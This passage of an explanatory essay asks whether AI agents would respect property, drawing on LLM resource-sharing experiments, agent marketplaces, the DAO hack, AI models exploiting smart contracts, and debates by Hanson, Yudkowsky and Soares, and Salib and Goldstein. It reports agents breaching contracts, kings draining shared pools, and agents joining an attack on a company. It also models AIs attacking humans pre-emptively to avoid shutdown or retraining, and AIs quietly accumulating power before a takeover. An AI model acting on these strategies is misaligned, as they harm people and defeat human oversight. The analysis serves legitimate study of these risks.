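| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more.

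A selfish king would have behaved differently, so the results don't show that power made the king selfish. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Suppose each of the other three takes $15. If the king takes the remaining $75, its payoff is 25 and the game ends. If it also takes $15, its payoff is 20 and the pool refills. Taking $15 every round would earn the king 240 over 12 rounds, compared with 25 for taking everything in the first. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, kings running GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round and then took a large share, roughly as a patient, selfish ruler would.

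Most of the collapses were therefore mistakes, even from the king's point of view. The models could do the reasoning when Borah asked them directly. GPT-4o mini, for example, always identified a sustainable amount to take, yet as king it destroyed the pool in the first round of every run. A more competent king might treat its subjects better, much as a patient caravan owner in west-central Africa preferred lending to plundering. But that depends on the resource, because a king has to leave some fish in the lake for the stock to recover, whereas it could seize a data centre and keep using it.

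The king's power in this game came from the software, not from greater ability. Market experiments compare agents of different ability, but in markets where nobody can steal. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and buy from them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

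Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more on average, bought one for $2.45 less and completed about two more deals. The average price was about $22, so Opus had an advantage of roughly 11% to 12% on each deal. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they had done worse.

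Simulated negotiations give advantages of a similar size:

- In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the price reduction that a weak buyer obtained varied by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling. Larger models got better prices in both roles.
- In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), differences in ability between models from one company moved the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. Differences in patience moved it by about 40.

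In the second experiment, the stronger models won more by holding out longer. Overall ability did not reliably predict which side would do better when the models came from different companies.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals to let agents deal only with others of similar ability, or to guarantee everyone a basic level of service. Someone would have to run either scheme. Without such a scheme, a weaker agent would probably lose a little on every trade, but it could still refuse a bad offer and keep what it had. A stronger agent that was free to steal could take away that option, and then a 12% disadvantage in bargaining would be a poor guide to how much the weaker agent could lose.

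### Human text, incentives and wording

Perolat's agents learned only from their rewards, so incentives explain what they did. A language model's restraint is harder to interpret because it might come from calculation, from imitation of the people who wrote its training text, or from later training in which its developer rewarded good conduct. One way to separate these explanations is to vary the wording and the payoffs one at a time.

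Rehm showed voting agents the same exile law many times with small changes. Adding one sentence about how to see the choice could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In another test, a law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. Showing voters the full text of the law did not close this gap, though most of them described the removal correctly. Agents that calculated only their own gains would not have been swayed so easily.

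When fish were plentiful, the share of agents' votes for their own removal varied by no more than 9 percentage points across five versions of the wording. When the lake could not feed everyone, it varied by almost 90 points. Testing agents only in good times could make them look far more predictable than they would be in a crisis. Self-interest also affected votes. One Qwen model voted for removal laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when the preview named the model itself.

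The results of the contract experiment were similarly mixed. The timing of the breaches followed the payoffs, but an instruction could prevent most of them without changing the payoffs. This helps a developer who wants an honest agent, but it is less useful to B, which has to decide whether to trust A. B would need to know A's instructions and that nobody would rewrite them after B delivered, which is as hard to check as A's code.

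The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. The pool survived in every run with GPT-4o as king and in none with its successor, GPT-5, so newer models are not always more restrained. Nearly all of these experiments also use groups made up of copies of one model. Such copies are likely to reason alike, and each may correctly expect the others to act as it does. Independent agents with different training could not rely on that, and Curvo's mixed groups are a rare attempt to test how they would behave.

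## Observations of property enforced by code

In Rehm's fishery, researchers controlled the software that carried out the agents' laws, and companies ran the test markets where agents traded. A public blockchain also enforces rules by software, but no single party controls it, and people trust it with real money. Ethereum, one of the largest, has run since 2015 and has its own currency, ether.

### How a blockchain records ownership

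A blockchain is a shared list of transactions. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy and check every new entry. To pay someone 5 ether, an owner signs the instruction with a private key, a number that only the owner should know. The nodes can confirm that the signature matches the account without learning the key. They also check that the account holds 5 ether, and they reject the payment if either check fails.

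Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Now the Code Runs Itself* that a transaction is valid because it passes tests like these, whatever its purpose. The nodes do not check whether the owner made the payment by mistake or because of a lie.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out. Every node runs the same program on the same inputs and gets the same result, so nobody has to go to court or send an official to collect. Smart contracts could help with the bonds Dowd described, which work only if whoever holds them is honest. In the exchange of machine time, an agent that cheated got 25 instead of 15. Suppose A and B each deposit 12 in a smart contract that gives a cheat's deposit to its victim. A cheat then gets only 13, so both do better by being honest, even if they never meet again.

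A smart contract can't enforce a deal without information about who cheated. The blockchain's nodes can verify payments made on it, but not whether agent A's machines ran agent B's calculations. Someone must report that, and A could bribe or deceive whoever does. Smart contracts therefore work best for exchanging things that exist only on the blockchain.

### What stops participants from rewriting the record

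A cheat might try to erase a payment after receiving the goods. To make this difficult, computers called miners group transactions into blocks, and each block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old payment changes its block's fingerprint and breaks the link to every later block. To add a block on Bitcoin, a miner must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, as was true on Ethereum until 2022, and the nodes follow the chain with the most computing behind it. A cheat who altered an old block would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the chain that the other miners kept extending.

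If the cheat has a fraction q of the computing power, less than one half, and starts z blocks behind, its chance of ever catching up is

(q/(1−q))^z.

A cheat with 10% of the computing power has about one chance in 530,000 of catching up from six blocks behind. With 30% its chance is 0.6%, and with 45% it is 30%. A cheat with more than half is certain to catch up eventually. It could then undo its own payments and keep other people's transactions off the record. It still couldn't spend B's ether, because the nodes would reject any payment without B's signature.

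The puzzles tie influence to computing power because, if each name had one vote, an agent could create a thousand names and vote a thousand times. Ethereum dropped the puzzles in September 2022. Computers called validators now add the blocks, and their influence depends on how much ether they have deposited. Under either system, an agent that owned most of the chips or most of the coins could decide which transactions went through.

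### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016. In June someone took more than $60 million of it, about a third, as Morris (2016) reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*. Members could withdraw their money, but the program did not update its records properly when it paid them, so the attacker could withdraw the same money many times. The price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13.

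In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said that this was not theft. The fund's terms stated that its code overrode any other description of the deal, and the code allowed the withdrawals. The code also met some of Hadfield and Weingast's requirements for a common rule unusually well, because anyone could read it and it treated everyone alike. But the fund's own programmers had not noticed that it allowed the withdrawals, and many investors judged them by their ordinary idea of stealing.

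The program kept the attacker from moving the money for about a month. On 21 June a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether out of the fund for safekeeping, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*. The attacker had the other 3.6 million. The volunteers could have kept that money tied up indefinitely by following the attacker from one contract to the next, but they could not make the attacker give it back. Developers proposed that miners block the attacker's transactions, then dropped the plan after finding a serious flaw in it.

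The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that makes the new software incompatible with the old. It would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, regardless of the original code. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the software, that no single body could make this decision. Instead, ether holders would choose the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running a node, in a vote weighted by their holdings.

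More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork. *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, on Ethereum's own website, says that turnout was very low and that most people did not know about the vote. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, an account by opponents of the fork, puts turnout at 6% of all ether. It also says that the vote ended within 12 hours of its announcement and that one address cast a quarter of the votes. If so, an address with about 1.5% of all ether had a large influence on the result.

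The fork took place on 20 July. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners adopted it. Some of the others kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who owned ether before the split now had the same amount on both chains, Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. Investors could get their money back on the new chain, while the attacker kept the disputed coins on the old one. That September, Fortune (2016) reported that the old chain's coins were worth $119 million in total and that the attacker still had about 5% of them.

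### Enforcement by agreement among users

The two chains shared the same history until the fork and used the same cryptography, but they recorded different owners for 3.6 million ether. Each record mattered only to the extent that people used its chain. A currency is of little use if nobody else accepts it, so each user has reason to join the chain that others are likely to choose. The rules of a blockchain are therefore a convention, like ownership in the Hawk-Dove game, and a default setting can serve as a focal point.

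No group could force the rest to accept the fork. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* explains that developers can refuse to write a change, node operators can refuse to run it, and users can stop trading on the chain. Ethereum was therefore polycentric, and opponents of the fork could leave and keep their holdings.

The minority who stayed on the old chain were not safe from the majority. If 85% of the computing power moved to the new chain, less than a fifth of that power could have overwhelmed the 15% left behind. According to Ethereum Classic, prominent miners discussed attacking the old chain in this way and decided against it. The minority's property survived partly because of that decision.

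Reijers and colleagues compare the fork to a state of emergency, drawing on the legal theorist Carl Schmitt's view that the sovereign is whoever decides when to make an exception to the rules. They also warn that private interests may jointly exploit a system governed only by its own rules. Some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO, which held about 14% of all ether, so its investors had a motive to change the rules and unusual power to do so. Ethereum's community has since adopted a policy of not intervening when contracts fail, so victims of smaller thefts can't expect a similar rescue.

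Agents can also cooperate to harm outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, found that hundreds of AI agents had joined an attack on an outside company.

Splitting Ethereum was possible because anyone can copy a list of transactions. If two agents disagreed about who owned a data centre, each could record itself as the owner, but only one could control the machines.

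### Contract flaws that AI agents can find

When code determines who owns what, the agents that understand the code best have an advantage. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to test AI models in simulation on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Ten models together broke 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models might have learned about some of the real thefts in training, so the researchers separately counted the contracts exploited after the training data ended. From those contracts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took up to $4.6 million.

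The researchers also ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run on all the contracts, or $1.22 each, so the search made only a small profit.

The sums grew quickly as models improved. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 12 thefts reported in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. In the first study, the amount new models could take doubled about every 1.3 months. In the second, it doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models from Opus 4.5 onwards. These rates are rough because a few large contracts account for most of the money. Two flaws made up 92% of the value in the first study's sample of later thefts.

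Defenders can use the same models to check a contract before putting money into it, but B can fix only the flaws it finds with its own models. If A were much more capable, it could find others, or offer B a contract with a flaw that B would miss. By the reasoning in the DAO attacker's letter, A would rightfully own whatever it took. A society that treated code as the only law would therefore let its most capable agents take whatever the others had failed to protect.

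### When the cryptography weakens

An agent that could forge signatures could steal without exploiting a flaw in a contract, because the nodes would accept its thefts as ordinary payments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods.

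According to the statement, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public. They also do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so the statement does not show that any particular blockchain is at risk.

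An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended for the post-quantum era. That discovery affected no system in use, but the weaknesses in the December statement affect cryptography in use.

These weaknesses had always been in the mathematics, and people were safe only because nobody had found them. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that people come to trust a cryptographic system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. But one that has survived attempts by people may not survive attempts by much more capable agents. The first agent to find a weakness might keep it secret, and the others would go on trusting their signatures until they lost their money.

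A company can replace the cryptography in its systems by itself, but on a blockchain, users would have to agree on new rules and owners would have to move their holdings to new keys. Some owners would have lost their old keys or would not act in time. Users would then have to decide whether to freeze those owners' holdings or leave them for whoever could forge the signatures, and the decision could divide users as the DAO theft did.

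### The states behind the code

Even the DAO attacker relied on law as well as code. In a letter reposted in full to the nettime mailing list (substance investor, 2016), the attacker cites American law and threatens to sue anyone who helps seize the ether. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later found that the DAO's tokens were securities and subject to federal law.

States also protect this kind of property in less visible ways. Police and courts deter people from beating owners until they give up their keys, or from seizing the buildings where nodes run. Most people buy and sell ether through exchanges, which are companies subject to court orders. States also help maintain the cryptography. NIST set the post-quantum standards. In December 2026 the US government urged organisations to adopt them faster, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in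 Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

AI agents with no state over them could still use a blockchain to agree on who owned each data centre. This would prevent fights caused by mistakes about who owned what. But if one agent ignored the record and seized another's data centre, the other agents would need a reason to help the owner.

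## Arguments about whether advanced AI agents would respect property

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that even very powerful AIs would leave weaker owners alone, including humans, for fear that a robber who succeeded once might rob them next. Most of the debate since then has been about whether AIs would rob humans, but a weak AI agent would face much the same danger from a strong one.

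### Hanson's argument from precedent

Hanson thinks people should worry less about giving AIs human values than about sharing a law with them. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* he asks why strong majorities so seldom rob weak minorities today. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next. His argument has four premises:

1. A majority has to organise before it can rob a small group, and organising is costly.
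2. One successful robbery makes the next easier to organise, so each robber has more reason to fear becoming a victim.
3. If the small group lives and works among the majority, it will hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another victim. Its destruction would also disrupt other people's lives.
4. All this would remain true of AIs that grew powerful gradually and kept to the existing law at each step.

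Hanson concludes that AIs would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees. He adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advises against treating uploads (software copies of human minds) as property or banishing them to space or the seabed.

An invented example shows when the second premise matters. Ten agents hold 10 chips each, and nine of them can rob the tenth and share any chips not destroyed in the fight. If a second robbery follows, each of the nine is equally likely to be the victim.

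| Share of the victim's chips that fighting destroys | Each robber's gain from the first robbery | Average loss from a second | Chance of a second robbery that makes the first a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Half | 0.56 | 0.59 | About 95% |
| Four fifths | 0.22 | 0.91 | About 24% |

If fighting destroys nothing, a second robbery that follows the precedent of the first only moves resources between agents, so on average the first robbers lose nothing from it. Precedent therefore mainly deters agents that dislike risk, or that would lose a lot because robbery is wasteful. The waste could include investments that owners no longer make because they fear robbery.

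Hanson's comparison to retirees also favors his argument, because young people expect to grow old and many love their parents, whereas an AI would not expect to become human.

### An agreement that leaves humans out

AIs could respect one another's property without respecting everyone's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares humans to a hen whose owner takes her eggs. Nobody who sees him take them concludes that he is a thief. Similarly, one AI could see another take a human's land and still trust it to keep a contract.

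In the example of the ten agents, this would change the chance of a second robbery. If the robbers were all AIs and the victim was human, each robber could see that the group still had a rule against robbing AIs. Fear of precedent would then deter the AIs from robbing one another but not from robbing the human.

A rule that AIs may rob humans but not each other is safest for the AIs when everyone can tell who counts as an AI. If the population included uploads, people with computers in their brains and AIs of every level of ability, it would be unclear whom the rule protected. A weak AI agent may be safer than a human, because if strong AIs began to rob weak ones, every agent except the strongest would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next.

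But AIs might find another line between insiders and outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to make this easier. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them, and a weak AI might not be able to either. The agents that could verify one another's promises would then have a reason to deal with each other and a clear way to tell who belonged to their group.

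AIs may also need general rules less than people do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement, gives several reasons why people need them: people can remember and process only so much, show favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. They would still need some way to divide chips that they want for different purposes, but they might do this through detailed bargains with one another, in which agents with little to offer would do badly.

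Rules would still have the advantage that others can check whether an agent follows them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an essay that partly defends Hanson, compares advanced AIs to companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but it is almost impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. Similarly, B could see whether A had taken its chips, even if B had no idea what A was thinking. The essay applies this argument only to a world where AIs improve in small steps and none outgrows the rest of society for a long time.

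### How trade could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their argument on trade instead of precedent. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company has reason to replace an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to attack first.

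The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second. The middle column shows the case where AIs have only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In this case, humans exploit AIs by making them work mostly for human goals, but do not attack them.

| What the two sides do | No rights | Right not to be deleted | Contract and property rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs attack, humans attack or exploit | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
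| AIs attack, humans leave them alone | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs hold back, humans attack or exploit | 0 and 5,000 | 1,500 and 3,500 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

A right not to be deleted makes obedience worth 1,500 to AIs, more than the 1,000 they get by fighting humans who exploit them. But this peace is fragile. AIs obey only if they get more than 1,000, and humans prefer to exploit them only if they keep more than 3,000, so the two payoffs must add up to more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 in total instead of 5,000, no right of this kind could prevent war. AIs would also attack humans who stopped exploiting them. And AIs would have reason to doubt that the right would last, since humans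 lose whatever AIs gain from it.

Contract and property rights work differently because both sides gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each small trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. In Barnett (2024), *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post with the same title as the paper, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that an early version of the paper matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

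In this model, courts enforce small contracts, but they cannot enforce a promise not to attack, because no courts would be left after a successful attack. The peace between humans and AIs therefore has to be self-enforcing. A and B have no courts, so their small contracts would have to be self-enforcing too.

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only for very patient agents. Endless trade has a present value of 3/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For a less patient agent, no number of trades is enough. An agent that traded once a day would need a yearly discount factor of only about 0.8, but one that traded once a year would need 0.9994.

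The model also assumes that an attacker gains only once from what it seizes. Land and chips keep producing after they are seized, and an attacker that could earn an extra 4 a round from them would always do better than by trading for 3. A more patient agent would then have more reason to attack, as in the earlier example of permanent expropriation. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the weaker side is worth more to the stronger as a trading partner than its resources would be without it.

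Even if trade is worth more, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If each side values lasting trade at 6,000, it should attack when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000 and falls to 9% if it is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help the two sides expect peace from each other. They would give AIs rights before AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up a chance to exploit AIs safely, which would make the signal believable.

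Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence that trade was the cause, because researchers chose at random who could trade, but it measured votes, not violence. Neither case involves a group that could easily destroy the other and use its land as well as the other group did.

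Wealth from trade can also attract robbers. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize everything they owned. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, since they could not recover loans to those who were imprisoned. The country lost much of its trade, but the inquisitors kept what they had seized. A strong AI agent could similarly gain by robbing a trading partner while other agents bore most of the losses.

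### AIs that outgrow the bargain

Salib and Goldstein apply their argument only to AIs of moderate power. Humans can control a weak AI without giving it rights, and an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself would have no reason to respect rights. A moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become that powerful. It could trade peacefully, buy chips and weapons with the proceeds, and attack once it was sure to win.

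Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons and political influence. An AI that broke these rules would lose money or its right to trade. For the same reason, they would not give AIs a general right to privacy, or to copy themselves or make themselves smarter. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty would have to reflect how much closer it brought the AI to overpowering everyone else.

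A group of AI agents could try to impose similar limits on its members by refusing to trade with any that grew too fast. But this would be an arms-control agreement, which is harder to keep than a rule against theft. A member might break it inside a sealed building, where the others couldn't see, and it would need them less as it grew.

Salib and Goldstein also propose making war worse for the AIs by building an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over. Most people could live without those chips, so the threat would be much more believable than a threat to burn their own crops. AI agents could not use this tactic against each other as easily, because the chips one agent wants are also the ones the other runs on.

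### Comparative advantage

Economists argue that people and AIs could both gain from trade even if AIs were better at every task. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up least. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in legal work, so she hires an accountant who charges $300, even though the accountant is slower.

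Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of chips. Controlling repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes, so the AI may do better to pay humans for repairs, however slow they are. If it is short of energy instead, hiring humans makes no sense, because they need energy too and use it less efficiently. The AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

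Salib and Goldstein hope that a more powerful AI would be less likely to run short of energy, since it might invent cheap fusion. But an AI with an unlimited goal would presumably keep building chips until it ran short of something else, and energy and land are obvious candidates.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, challenges a hidden premise of the principle of comparative advantage. He illustrates the principle with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia can make 10 hot dogs in 6 hours or 15 buns in 4. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

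But the principle of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, and if Sylvania's land would save it two, it gains more by taking the land, provided conquest takes little effort. Yudkowsky points out that the principle assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. It did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Nor did it save horses from slaughter once there were cars, an example that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses.

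The wage may also be too low to cover an agent's running costs. Suppose A would pay B at most 5 a day for its work, and B needs electricity worth 8 a day to keep running. Both can gain from the deal, but B shuts down unless it has another source of income. If B owns a generator that produces the other 3 a day in electricity, it can keep running, but then A has a reason to take the generator.

None of this shows that A would attack, because better technology could make trade easier as well as war, for example by helping A and B communicate and check each other's work. Anyone predicting an attack has to argue that seizing B's resources would get easier more quickly than trading with B would. That seems more likely for land, which A can use without B, than for skills that only B has. Similarly, caravans in Africa could seize livestock but not ivory that nobody had gathered yet.

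### Whether a small holding is safe

Some people expect AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and that Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a tiny part of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would leave one only if it cared about something there.

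Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a small group may not own enough to be worth robbing. Both can be right, depending on what the strong agent has to do to take the property. If B keeps its chips in a guarded building, A must organise an attack, and a few chips may not be worth the effort. The Sun's light is different, because the AI would take Earth's share just by completing its collectors. A weak agent is therefore safer owning things that others would have to make a separate effort to take than owning a share of something they are already using up.

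People now own nearly everything on Earth, so the first AIs able to take it would have a great deal to gain.

Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with a modest share. He argues that if a company built one that settled in the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Competition between developers would favour AIs that pursue their goals more persistently, even if many possible AIs would leave their neighbours alone. This argument depends on which AIs companies would build, and customers might also pay for AIs that respect other people's property.

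### Agents that merge

If AI agents could combine, they might respect each other's property only temporarily. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could merge their minds or together build a successor that pursued both their goals. They do not claim that this will happen, and they say it is hard to predict whether there would be many AIs or only one.

Agents that merge no longer waste resources guarding against each other. When A and B fought over a stock of chips worth 100, each spent 25 on weapons and netted 25. A successor that gave their goals equal weight would need no weapons, so it could spend 50 on each agent's goals, twice what each netted by fighting.

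Each merger would also put pressure on the agents outside it. Suppose A has 40 chips, B and C have 30 each, and strength depends on the number of chips. If B and C merge, their successor has 60 and can rob A. A would want to join them before being robbed, but they could demand most of its chips in return. If A and B had merged first, C would have been in that position instead. The values that ended up in control could therefore depend partly on which agents merged first.

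A merger is still better for the weaker partner than conquest, because the successor they agree to build pursues some of each partner's goals, whereas after a war only the winner's goals count. The partners' original holdings would be reflected in how much weight the successor gives to each one's goals. Someone who hopes that many different values will shape the future might find this outcome acceptable, even though it ends in a singleton.

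Merging requires more trust than trade does. Each agent must be sure that the successor has the goals they agreed on, and a more capable partner could hide a flaw in the successor's design, just as it could in a smart contract. Each agent must also hand over its chips to the successor, and an agent that kept some could later use them against the successor. The agents could transfer the chips in small steps and check the successor after each one. But an agent too weak to check the design would have to trust the others completely, and they would have little reason to merge with an agent they could rob instead.

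### Losing control without a theft

Weak owners could also lose their power while everyone obeyed the law. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 30%, humans own 58% after 20 years and 2% after 40. By then humans are seven times as rich as at the start, and nobody has taken anything from them, but AIs own almost all the money that can pay for guards, lawyers and political campaigns.

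Humans could slow this down by investing in the businesses that AIs run. If both groups earned the same return and saved the same share of their income, each group's share of total wealth would not change. This would work only while AIs kept paying dividends to shareholders who could not force them to pay.

Taxes could also drive out weak owners. Suppose a woman earns 20 a year and lives in a house on land worth 100. Under a 2% land tax, she pays 2 a year. If AIs want so much land for data centres that the value of hers rises to 2,000, her tax becomes 40, twice her income, and she has to sell, even though the tax rate is the same for everyone and has not changed. AIs that use their land more profitably can afford to pay.

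An AI might oppose such a tax if it expected to fall behind. But the most productive agents would have less to fear, and they might have the most influence over the law. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign companies and immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though many of these taxpayers cannot vote. They explain that a country that did so would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans could rely on the same protection only while they had something to offer.

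Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey them. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict exactly how the people would gain control, but it would be surprising if they never did.

Mice are an extreme case, because they cannot understand what they own or complain when they lose it. Children who inherit fortunes usually keep them, although adults manage the money. But other adults watch these trustees, and courts can punish them. Humans who relied on AIs to manage their property would need other AIs to watch the managers, and would have to trust those too. If AIs also wrote the laws and judged disputes, they could change what ownership meant without breaking the law.
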